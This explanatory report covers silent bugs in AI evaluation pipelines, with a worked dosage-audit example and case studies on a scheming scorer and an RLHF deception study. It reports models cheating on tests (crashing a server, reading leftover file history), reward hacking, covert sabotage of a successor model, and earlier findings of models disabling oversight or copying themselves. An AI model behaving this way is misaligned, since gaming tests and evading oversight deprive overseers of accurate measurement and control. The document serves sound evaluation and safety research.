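# Hidden errors in AI evaluation pipelines that produce convincing but false findings

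## From model outputs to an audit finding: the steps and where errors go unseen

An AI audit checks a claim about an AI model, for example that it answers medical questions accurately or does not deceive its users. Auditors increasingly automate this work with an evaluation pipeline, which is code that sends test inputs to the model, collects and scores its replies, and computes a statistic. The auditor bases the finding on that statistic.

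Some mistakes in evaluation pipelines stop the program with an error message, and somebody repairs them. A silent error lets the program run to the end and return a plausible result. The apparent effect it creates is an artifact, because it comes from the measurement and not from the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of governments, warns that bugs can change results in ways "not immediately visible in aggregate statistics". The practices that would guard against such bugs are new. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

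### One small audit in five steps

In a hypothetical example, a developer advertises that its model answers 80% of questions about drug doses correctly, and a hospital asks an auditor to check. The auditor writes 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, A to D. The developer's claim is true, and the model answers exactly 80 of these 100 questions correctly. An audit without errors would report 80% and support the claim.

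The harness is the software that presents the questions to the model, runs it and records what it does. For each question, the harness saves a transcript, the full record of one run, including the model's actions and the replies it received. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists checking whether an evaluation worked as intended as one use of such records.

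The harness first turns each question into the text the model will receive. Chat models are trained on text in which markers separate the operator's instructions from the user's words, and the harness needs to arrange the markers in the same way. If it leaves them out, the model still replies, but less well. If the model then answers 10 fewer questions correctly, the audit reports 70 correct answers instead of 80. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) lists this mistake among the "silent bugs" of evaluation and attributes the resulting failures to the mismatched format, not to the limits of the model's reasoning.

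The next step is to run the model. The harness often reaches the model through an outside hosting company, and some hosts cut replies off at a shorter length than the harness requested. Suppose 20 questions need long calculations, and the replies to them stop before the final answer. The model would otherwise have got 14 of them right, so the score falls to 66. A breakdown by difficulty then supports the convincing but false finding that the model cannot handle long calculations.

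Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, encountered cut-off replies, empty replies and requests that failed because of rate limits when it ran the same open models through different hosts. It also found that a fault in the connection through OpenRouter, an intermediary service, kept one host, Amazon Bedrock, from receiving the correct setting for how long the model should reason. All three levels of reasoning gave the same performance, so anyone studying the effect of reasoning on that host would have concluded that there was none.

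In the third step, a scorer processes the replies. A scorer is the rule, program or model that turns an output or transcript into a score or label. Here it only has to find the chosen letter, so the auditor writes a rule that takes the first capital A, B, C or D standing on its own. But some replies open with words like "A patient with kidney disease needs less", and the rule records the article "A" as the answer. In 13 of these replies, the model chose another option correctly but loses the point. In one, it chose C when the right answer was A, and it gains a point. The score is 80 − 13 + 1 = 68.

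The program then compares the letters with the ground truth, meaning the labels, answer keys or tests that the pipeline treats as correct. Suppose the answer key file has a stray blank line after question 80, so the last 20 answers are compared with the wrong entries. The model got 16 of those 20 right, but only about 5 now match, by chance, so the score is 69 instead of 80. If the blank line had come after question 1, nearly every answer would have been compared with the wrong entry. The score would have been near 25, about what guessing would produce, and the auditor would have looked for the cause.

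The last step is to calculate the score and its uncertainty. The 100 questions are a sample of all the dosage questions the auditor might have written, and a different 100 would have given a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the auditor repeated the exercise many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula. For a share p of right answers on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the interval is p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 80 right out of 100, the standard error is 4 points and the interval runs from about 72% to 88%. Intervals calculated this way are slightly too narrow for small tests. In simulations reported in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), they contained the true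 rate only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from about 71% to 87%.

The usual formula gives each of the four wrong scores above, from 66 to 70, an interval that ends below 80. The auditor would therefore report, with statistical backing, that the developer had exaggerated.

An error can also arise in the statistics alone. Suppose the harness put each question to the model four times and the program treats the 400 answers as 400 separate questions. The interval is then half as wide as it should be, because four identical answers to one question carry no more information than one. If this set of questions happened to be a little hard and the model got 75, the proper interval would be 66.5 to 83.5, which includes 80. The faulty interval runs from 70.8 to 79.2, so the auditor would again wrongly accuse the developer.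 Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was about three times as large once he allowed for the grouping of questions by passage. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### False positives and false negatives

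A false positive is a negative case that the scorer labels positive, and a false negative is a positive case that the scorer misses. If "correct" is the positive label, the letter rule above produced 1 false positive and 13 false negatives. In an audit for deception, the positive label is "deceptive", so a false positive is an honest reply labelled deceptive.

When replies are free text, a second language model often does the scoring. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out what the errors of such a judge do to the final score. Let θ be the true share of right answers, q₁ the share of right answers that the judge accepts and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The expected score is

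θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)·(1 − q₀).

In their example, the judge rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. In the dosage audit, it would accept 72 of the 80 right answers and 6 of the 20 wrong ones, for a score of 78. Fourteen of the 100 verdicts are wrong, yet the total is only two points off. Under the same judge, a weaker model with 50 right answers would score 60, and a stronger one with 95 would score 87. The judge shrinks the gap between them from 45 points to 27, and a reader who sees only the scores can't detect this.

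### Baselines, probes and leakage

A score is hard to interpret without a baseline, which is a method or condition to compare the model's result with. The simplest baseline is guessing, which would get about 25 of 100 questions right when each has four options. A blind baseline is a classifier that lacks the information the test is meant to depend on, so if it does better than guessing, the test can be partly solved by a shortcut. For the dosage audit, the auditor could train a classifier on the four answer options without the question. If it picked the right option 60 times in 100, the options would contain clues to the answer (perhaps the right one is usually the longest). The model's score of 80 would then be much weaker evidence of medical knowledge.

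Some audits examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from these activations, such as whether the coming answer will be right. A common measure for probes is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The audit has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which makes 1,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. An AUROC of 0.9 means that the probe scores the right answer higher in 1,440 of those pairs, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

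Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the method being tested. If the probe's training examples included reworded copies of the test questions, the probe could score 0.9 by matching the questions to those copies, and the score would not show how well it performs on new questions.

### Why these errors survive

The most obvious reason errors go unseen is that a wrong score, such as 68, can look as plausible as a correct one. *Ekka* (2026) studied 70 reported faults in the software that runs language models and found that the most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked valid while benchmark scores fell. The AI developer Anthropic, in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats a success rate of zero over many attempts as most often the sign of a broken task, but this helps only when the error is large enough to wipe out the score. Nor can a program simply search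 for wrong outputs. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains that no universal test exists because what counts as correct depends on the function, the data and the context.

A false result also often agrees with what the analyst expected. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to confirm on small runs that results fall broadly in the expected range, and to investigate substantial departures from the developer's own figures. These checks are sensible, but they miss errors that bring a result closer to the expected figure. For example, a rival model might also be advertised at 80% but answer only 70% of the dosage questions correctly. If the scorer wrongly adds 10 points, the audit result matches the advertised figure, so nobody checks the code.

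Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that the model GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% on an easy science test in one question format and 26.5%, about chance, in another. If the less favourable format had been standard at the time, they write, they could very plausibly have concluded that their training dataset was "garbage" and spent many hours on the wrong problem.

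A larger test reduces random error but not bias. Random error is the variation that comes from which questions happen to be in the test. It can push a score above or below the true value, and its typical size shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions. Bias pushes the score in the same direction every time the test is repeated, by an amount that does not depend on the number of questions. For example, if a fault in the scorer lowers the dosage score by 5 points, from the true 80% to 75%, adding questions will not correct it.

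| Questions | Expected score | 95% confidence interval | Contains the true 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 66.5% to 83.5% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 75% | 72.3% to 77.7% | No |
| 10,000 | 75% | 74.2% to 75.8% | No |

The auditor does not reject the advertised claim with 100 questions but wrongly rejects it with 10,000, and the narrow interval makes this false finding look stronger.

Survey researchers have seen this pattern in cases where the truth later became available. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, was wrong by 37 percentage points on average, while a designed survey of 2,700 was wrong by 14. The larger survey's size did not cause its larger error, since the two surveys recruited people differently, but it did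 not prevent the error either.

Analysts can try to correct for the judge's bias. Once humans have labelled enough answers to estimate the judge's error rates, the formula of Lee and colleagues can be used in reverse to estimate true accuracy from the judge's score. This assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled answers as on the answers being scored. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, correcting both scores with error rates measured on only one model. On one subject, the corrected comparison indicated with high confidence that the worse model was better, because the judge's accuracy differed between the two models' answers.

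### Errors, design choices and gaming

Some differences in scores come from design choices rather than errors. Epoch AI looked at how four popular evaluation libraries run GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 science questions, and found that each words the prompt differently. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, changing the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions) shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. An analyst can state and defend choices like these, and a colleague can disagree with them. A silent error is code that does something its author didn't intend and would fix if they saw it.

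Corrected scores often reflect both error fixes and other changes to the evaluation. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. A researcher at the company then found several faults in the evaluation, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Anthropic reports only the combined change, so it is unknown how much of the difference the errors caused.

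A model can also cheat on its test. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators have implemented it. In at least 4.8% of the runs CAISI recorded for one internal hacking test, the model succeeded by cheating. It crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Here the misleading score comes from the model's behavior, which the transcript shows, whereas the stray blank line in the answer key distorts any model's score regardless of its behavior. Some errors involve both the pipeline and the model's behavior. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the file history of earlier attempts, which the pipeline had wrongly left in place.

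The nine cases that follow, most of them from 2025 and 2026, were selected because both the error and the corrected result are on record. This excludes errors that nobody found or that somebody fixed without publishing, so the cases do not show how common silent errors are.

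## A scorer that reported scheming where there was none

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a review from the UK AI Security Institute, defines scheming as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". The review takes this to mean that a system has goals people did not intend, pursues them without instruction, and knows that they differ from the intended goals and hides this. An evaluator can't observe most of this directly, but can pick a visible action to stand for the hidden intent and write a scorer that checks for that action.

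In a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, Ugwuanyi and co-authors described how scorers of this kind misled them twice in one project. One scorer reported scheming by a model that had done nothing wrong, and the other recorded almost no reaction from a model that had reacted every time.

### The set-up and the metric

The team wanted to know whether models behave differently when they believe they are being tested than when they believe they are in real use. *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025), a talk on research done with OpenAI, lists models' ability to recognise tests among the things that complicate both training and evaluation.

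The harness was a community re-implementation of one from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming. Apollo's earlier work had shown that a model with a goal and an obstacle will sometimes disable oversight, try to copy itself or protect its goal against changes. In each run, the harness starts an agent in an isolated computing environment, gives it a memo saying that it is either in an evaluation phase or in production, and sets it a task. The agent then has up to 20 turns to run commands and read the results.

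The metric is the share of runs with a covert action under the production memo minus the share under the evaluation memo. If a model acted covertly in 6 of 10 production runs and 2 of 10 evaluation runs, the gap would be 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.40. A positive gap means that the model held back when it believed someone was watching.

The team ran eight sets of experiments, varying the scenario, the wording of the goal, the amount of reasoning and other conditions, and the gap stayed within a couple of points of zero almost everywhere. The models did notice the memo, so inattention does not explain the missing gap. With an explicit memo that warned of logging, review and possible use in retraining, in 60% to 87% of runs the models wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation.

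The one exception was OpenAI's o1, which had a gap of +0.40, by far the largest in the project, when given a goal that stressed its own survival. The team nearly repeated the experiment to confirm this, but a repeat would have used the same scorer and could well have produced the same result.

### How an empty file became a violation

In one family of scenarios, the model must write a ranking to ranking.json. The harness creates this file with an empty list in it before the run begins. The scorer checks the file for the required items and treats missing items as a covert violation. It labels each turn separately and labels the whole run a violation if any turn is one.

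An imaginary run by a model that does exactly what it should shows the result.

| Turn | What the model does | Contents of the file | Label for the turn | Label for the run so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the file | Empty list | Violation | Violation |
| 2 | Reads the items to rank | Empty list | Violation | Violation |
| 3 | Writes the full ranking | All required items | No violation | Violation |
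| 4 | Reports that it has finished | All required items | No violation | Violation |

The scorer could not distinguish a list the model had emptied from one it had not yet filled, so it flagged practically every run in which the model read the file before writing to it, as a careful worker would. The team discovered this by reading the transcripts. Summerfield and colleagues describe a similar discovery in the 1970s, when the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of the chimpanzee Nim and saw that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting its signs.

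The team recalculated and found that 676 of the 712 affected runs (95%) were false positives. The gap for o1 fell from +0.40 to 0.00. The team repaired the scorer, rewrote the affected reports and withdrew the finding.

For o1 to show a gap of +0.40 without scheming, the scorer's false positives must have been more common under the production memo. The same scorer judged the runs under both memos, so errors that were equally common under each would have cancelled when one rate was subtracted from the other. As with the judge in the dosage audit, such errors can shrink a true gap but can't create one.

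Chance could produce such a gap in a small experiment. Suppose o1 had five runs under each memo, the number in one of the team's other experiments, and opened the file first in eight of the ten, triggering a false flag each time. The two runs without a false flag would both fall under the evaluation memo in 10 of the 45 possible arrangements, or 22%. In those cases, the reported gap would be 5/5 − 3/5 = +0.40. The gap could also have a systematic cause, since a memo about production might make a model inspect its files more carefully.

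The same problem affects comparisons between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two systems that both produce harmful output in half of all attempts. A scorer that is right 80% of the time on each can still report 60% for one and 46% for the other if its mistakes are mostly false positives on the first and mostly false negatives on the second.

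A colleague of the team found a related fault in a scenario about ranking emails. The scorer counted any reordering as a covert violation, even when the model did it openly, and gave every model a scheming rate of 1.00. Few analysts would accept a rate of 1.00 for every model without checking it, but a gap of +0.40 in a single model is easier to believe.

A scorer can also mistake an untouched starting state for success. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is that nothing changes. An agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the tasks, while one based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Dummy programs could also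 be used to test scorers of scheming. One that only opened ranking.json would have been scored as scheming on its first turn.

### What supports the corrected result

After the repair, the team found no statistically significant gap in any model. The largest remaining gap was +0.27, for Claude Opus in an experiment with five runs per condition, and it did not recur. A model that acts covertly in none of five runs could still do so up to 52% of the time, by the exact 95% confidence interval. The evidence for a gap near zero therefore comes from the many experiments taken together.

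Other work found similar results. A colleague tested three more models in six scenarios and found that the rate of scheming didn't depend on whether the model believed its reasoning was private or on how strong its goal was. According to the team, a concurrent paper from Google DeepMind and the research programme LASR also found rates close to zero, with one model reaching 3% in one scenario. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and Ho, 2026), a separate DeepMind study, gave Gemini models opportunities to scheme during coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code. The models did not scheme unprompted, though they sometimes did when the prompt encouraged them to act as independent agents or gave them a hidden goal.

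These studies make a gap of zero for o1 plausible, but they used other models and did not rescore o1's runs. The count of 676 false positives comes from one team, which both made the error and measured it. The mechanism is easier to accept than the exact count, because anyone who knows the scorer's rule and the file's starting contents can work out how the false label arose.

### Why "any turn counts" inflates errors

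In the ranking scenario, the error on the first turn was practically certain. But a rule that flags a run for a single bad turn causes trouble even with a scorer that is nearly always right. If the scorer wrongly flags an innocent turn with probability f, and the errors on different turns are independent, an innocent run of T turns escapes with probability (1 − f)^T. The chance of a false flag is therefore

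1 − (1 − f)^T.

With f = 2% and T = 20, the rate for the whole run is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. To keep that rate at 5%, the scorer could make an error on only about 0.26% of turns.

The rule is also more likely to falsely flag longer runs. At the same 2% chance per turn, a run of 5 turns with no scheming has a 10% chance of being flagged. A model that takes 20 turns would appear to scheme 23 percentage points more often than one that finishes in 5, even if neither schemed. This could produce a gap between memos if one of them made the model work for more turns.

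Errors in real runs are rarely independent, since a file that causes one scoring error tends to cause more. If the errors filled every turn of a few runs and occurred nowhere else, the share of runs with at least one error would be 2%, the same as the error rate per turn. That share can't exceed the number of turns times the error rate per turn (T × f), here 40%, however the errors are distributed.

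Chouldechova and colleagues used the same formula to criticise comparisons of methods for getting models to answer harmful requests. One published comparison reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 attempts at each request and needed only one success, while the older method was scored on a single reply. With 392 attempts, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues then gave Llama 2 7B unmodified requests, repeating each one 50 times at a setting that made the replies very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The individual labels may all be correct, but the rate is high because succeeding at least once in 50 attempts is easier than succeeding on the first.

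Long runs can also raise a scorer's error rate for other reasons. In *OSReward* (2026), a test of models that judge whether computer-using agents have completed their tasks, the false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37% on runs longer than 16 steps. The judges saw only the last five screenshots, which were not enough to confirm that a long task was complete. An analyst who finds more flags on longer runs therefore has to work out the cause.

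It makes sense to count a change on any turn, because a model might switch off a monitoring program on turn 3 and restore it on turn 9, and a scorer that inspected only the final state would miss this. A narrower fix for the empty-file error is to count a change only if one of the model's own commands caused it.

### A model that objected openly and scored 12%

The second failure came from an experiment on how models protect their goals. In the original scenario, the operator turns a defensive security agent into an attack agent. This threatens the model's goal and would also harm other people, so the model could be reacting to either. To separate the two motives, the team created versions with only the threat to the goal, only the harm, or neither. Summerfield and colleagues had criticised research on scheming for lacking such control conditions.

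In the harm-only version, the model keeps its goal, but the operator is about to deploy a harmful successor alongside it. The scorer for covert action reported 12% for Claude Opus 4.6, which made the model look nearly indifferent to harm that did not involve the model itself. The team then built a classifier that labels each transcript covert (the model secretly sabotages the successor), transparent (it objects through legitimate channels, for instance by recommending against deployment in its report) or none. Claude was classified as responding in all 60 runs, covertly in 12% and transparently in the other 88%.

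The table gives the results for all six models in the harm-only version. The scorer's rates are the classifier's rates minus the gap the team published, so rounding may shift them by a point.

| Model | Runs | Covert action, by the scorer | Any response, by the classifier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60 | 12% | 100% (94–100%) |
| Minimax-M3 | 33 | 0% | 79% (62–89%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 39 | 25% | 87% (73–94%) |
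| DeepSeek-V4 | 38 | 60% | 84% (70–93%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 92% | 92% (74–98%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 100% | 91% (62–98%) |

The scorer's results range from total inaction to constant action across the models, whereas the classifier's results show that all of them usually respond and differ mainly in whether they do so openly. The team had been about to drop Minimax from the study because it seemed to do nothing. For DeepSeek-R1, the scorer's rate is higher than the classifier's. The team attributes this to a remnant of the empty-file fault, though 11 runs are too few to conclude much.

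This failure differs from the coding bug in the ranking scenario because the scorer was correct within its own narrow definition. Claude did act covertly in about 12% of the runs, and a flawless program using the same definition would have reported the same number. In the ranking scenario, a flawless program would have reported a gap of zero for the empty file. The 12% figure correctly measures how often the model secretly sabotages its successor. The mistake was to read it as how often the model responds to the harmful plan, since the scorer gives an open objection and complete silence the same label.

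Bean and colleagues would treat this as a problem of construct validity, which is how well a score supports a claim about the phenomenon being studied. Of the 445 benchmark papers they reviewed, only 53.4% offered any evidence of it. Chouldechova and colleagues give the absurd example of a safety test that defines undesirable behavior as any reply containing the word "hibiscus". A program could apply this definition without error and still measure nothing of interest.

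### How well the team checked the new classifier

A replacement classifier can also have faults. The team revised the classifier's labelling rules three times against one set of transcripts, so agreement on that set would have overstated how well it worked. For the final check, an annotator labelled 35 held-out transcripts by hand, blind. The annotator found 15 covert responses, 9 transparent ones and 11 transcripts with no response, and the classifier's labels matched on all 35.

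The team reports this as a Cohen's kappa of 1.00. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance as κ = (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed share of matching labels and e is the share expected by chance. With these three groups, e is about 0.35. A single disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.96.

The classifier made no mistakes on 35 transcripts, but its true error rate could still be as high as 10%, the upper end of the exact 95% interval. The mistake that matters for Claude's result is reporting a response where there was none. Only 11 of the transcripts could have revealed that mistake, so its rate could be as high as 28%. Even at that rate, if the classifier missed no real responses, the lower end of Claude's interval would fall only from 94% to about 92%, so the main finding does not depend on a perfect classifier.

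The version with neither threat nor harm provides another check on whether the classifier tended to mistake routine remarks for objections. If it did, it should have found many responses there that the scorer had not counted. It found no such excess for five of the six models, and an excess of 5 percentage points for Minimax.

The check is also limited by its use of a single annotator, because it shows only that the classifier reproduces one person's reading of the transcripts. A second annotator might distinguish passing remarks from objections differently, and the published agreement doesn't measure how often the two would disagree.

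Runs known to be innocent are especially useful in such a check, as Mohammadi (2026) shows in *trajectory-judge*. He built a simulated customer-support desk in which a script produces correct runs, then made faulty copies by inserting one fault at a time. One small language model caught 99% of the faults but also flagged all 100 correct runs. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on the correct runs from the flag rate on their faulty copies, and for this judge the difference was about zero. The empty-file scorer would have failed the same test. A larger model that had to check each step flagged none of the 100 correct runs, which is still consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, a rate that high would make almost half of its flags false.

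The known runs also need to resemble the runs the scorer will score. Mohammadi tried a simple rule requiring the tools to appear in a fixed order. It raised no false alarms on his scripted runs, but it flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that his main set of rules had passed.

A scorer's accuracy can also vary from one model to another. Fiedler measured accuracy with Youden's J, which adds the share of right answers a judge accepts to the share of wrong answers it rejects, then subtracts 1. A useless judge scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on another's. Checking for such differences takes many labels. For the judge in the dosage audit, Lee and colleagues show a case in which it takes about 200 hand labels to narrow the interval for a single corrected score to less than 10 percentage points. The team's classifier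 seems much more accurate than that judge, but 35 transcripts divided among six models would average fewer than six each, too few to show whether it classifies Claude's transcripts as reliably as DeepSeek's.

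## Cut-off inputs in a study of models that mislead people

The scorers in the scheming project misread what models had done. A false finding can also start earlier, when a model never receives text that the analyst believes it has read. This happened in a study of whether training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people, where the missing text affected both the model's training and its test.

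Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the chat model's replies, and a reward model learns to imitate their ratings. The developer then trains the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scores higher. If people can't easily tell right answers from wrong ones, the chat model might raise its score by becoming more convincing instead of more correct. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without getting better at what the reward stands for.

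In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that models trained with RLHF can learn to mislead people, and that this works on real people. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, for example by prompting them to deceive or training them on rewards designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues wrote that the misleading behavior in their study arose under "a standard RLHF pipeline", which would mean that developers could cause it without knowing.

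### The human study

Two of the three experiments used QuALITY, a reading test with articles averaging about 5,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words in which a model processes text). Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Meta's Llama 2 7B had to pick one and argue for it. One experiment used a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgements of such arguments. The other used a general reward model, trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models.

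The third experiment used APPS, a set of programming problems. A pilot study had shown that people check a program with two or three simple tests, so the model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

Wen and colleagues then asked people to judge answers to 250 questions from each dataset, without telling them whether an answer came from the model before or after training. For the reading test, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question, with the article on the screen. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

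| Experiment | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the number of right answers can't explain the increase.

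Wen and colleagues also checked their code by training the model on true correctness instead of an imitation of human judgement. Its accuracy rose, which they took as a sign that their implementation was correct.

### The same letter in 88.5% of answers

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll on the conference's 2026 blog track, describes how they came to doubt the result. They wanted to extend the study by replacing human feedback with AI feedback, and began by rerunning the published code on the reading test with the general reward model. As in the original study, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. The rerun used the same inputs, so it also reproduced the error.

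Oddly, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers, and did so across several runs. Chandna and colleagues then tested the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released, which had not yet gone through RLHF. It answered B in 88.5% of cases, which Wen and colleagues had not known.

An accuracy score does not show such a habit. If the right answers are split evenly between A and B, a model that always picks B scores 50%. A model that guesses at random also scores about 50%, and a model that reads every article carefully but finds the questions very hard might too. Counting how often each model picks A and B distinguishes the first model from the other two.

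The odd pattern led Chandna and colleagues to the code that prepares the articles. The code cut each article off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but the code kept less than an eighth of that limit.

Chandna and colleagues estimated how many questions the model could still answer by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o the full and shortened articles and asking whether the shortened one still settled the answer beyond doubt. GPT-4o judged the shortened text insufficient for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples, which are held back from training. It answered 95% and 92% of the questions correctly from the full articles, so it could do the reading task. The researchers do not report comparing its judgments of sufficiency with human ones, but GPT-4o would have to be wrong very often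 for the cuts not to matter.

These figures put a rough ceiling on accuracy. If the model correctly answered all of the 11.4% of training questions it had enough text for and guessed on the others, it would score 11.4 + 88.6/2, or about 56%. Its accuracy before training was about 52%. Unless the options contained clues, training could add only about four points, so the study was almost certain from the start to find that correctness barely rose.

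### Why only persuasion could earn a reward

The reward model received even less information. The code sent it the question, the two options, and the trained model's answer and argument, but never the article.

In an invented example, a model in training must say whether a captain abandons her ship because of a mutiny or a fuel leak. The article mentions the leak on its third page, but the model receives only the opening, so it picks the mutiny and makes up a quotation in which the crew threatens the captain. The reward model is given a definite answer backed by a quotation and scores it highly. It would have received the same text and given the same score if the article had described a mutiny.

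The score therefore depended only on features of the argument, such as its fluency, confidence and use of quotations. Sound arguments may differ in style from unsound ones on average, and a reward model can learn to give higher scores to the style of sound arguments. But a model that can't determine the answer can use that style to argue for either option. It can always choose B without lowering its score, and raise its score by defending B well.

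Wen and colleagues noticed that the model made up quotations and statistics both before and after training, and that evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. They described this as a way RLHF teaches a model to mislead. The cut-off inputs also suggest another reading, because a model that has seen a tenth of an article has little real evidence to quote.

Their check on the code could not have exposed the problem with the reward model, because training on true correctness took the reward from the answer key instead. The rise in accuracy was evidence that the training responded to the reward, but not that the inputs were complete.

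The evaluators had the article and still accepted more wrong answers after the model's training, so the increase from 46.7% to 70.2% remains evidence about real people and this particular model. However, the cut-off inputs cast doubt on Wen and colleagues' explanation that ordinary RLHF caused the increase.

### What happened with the full articles

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model after making three main changes:

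- Both the trained model and the reward model received the full article.
- Llama 3.1 8B, which can take in 128,000 tokens, replaced Llama 2 7B.
- New prompts asked the trained model to reason first and answer afterwards, and gave the reward model fuller instructions for judging.

Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. The post's appendix reports a rise from 36% to 70% during training. A score of 36% is well below guessing, which suggests that some replies contained no usable answer. The appendix mentions replies that reached the length limit before the model gave its answer, especially early in training.

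Three changes had been made at once, so the improvement could have come from any of them. Chandna and colleagues therefore ran an ablation, an experiment that alters one component to find out what it contributes. They kept the new model and the new prompts but cut the articles short again and withheld them from the reward model.

| Training run | Model and prompts | Articles | Accuracy | Did accuracy fall as reward rose? |
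|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | Llama 2, original prompts | Cut, and withheld from the reward model | About 52% → 50% | Yes, slightly |
| All changes | Llama 3.1, new prompts | Full, for both models | 49% → 72% | No |
| Ablation | Llama 3.1, new prompts | Cut, and withheld from the reward model | Stayed near 50% | No |

The last two rows differ only in the articles, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference in accuracy. The first and last rows have the same cuts, but Chandna and colleagues saw reward hacking only in the first, so the cuts alone were not enough to produce it. Something about Llama 2 or the original prompts also contributed, and no run tested these separately. In the post's summary, they nevertheless attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, which their ablation does not support.

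One possible explanation is in the new prompts, which describe a checker that compares each quotation with the article and marks it as verified or unverified. The prompts also instruct the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. If those marks remained in the ablation, an invented quotation would have lowered the reward even though the reward model did not have the article. Chandna and colleagues did not test this.

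The answer also depends on what counts as reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues require accuracy to fall while the reward rises. Wen and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires only that the reward improves and correctness does not. In the ablation, the reward rose and accuracy stayed near chance, so the reward hacking may not have disappeared under the looser definition. Accuracy in the original set-up fell by only about two points. With 250 questions, the number in the human study, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about three points, so the fall could easily be random variation.

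The most informative run would have kept Llama 2 and the original prompts but supplied full articles. However, the average article is longer than Llama 2's input limit. Chandna and colleagues think it very unlikely that the model would still have hacked its reward to the same extent, because it could have gained so much by answering truthfully. Their guess is reasonable, but nobody has run the experiment. Each of their runs with full articles used eight high-end processors for about three days, and they cite a tight academic budget as the reason for the missing experiments.

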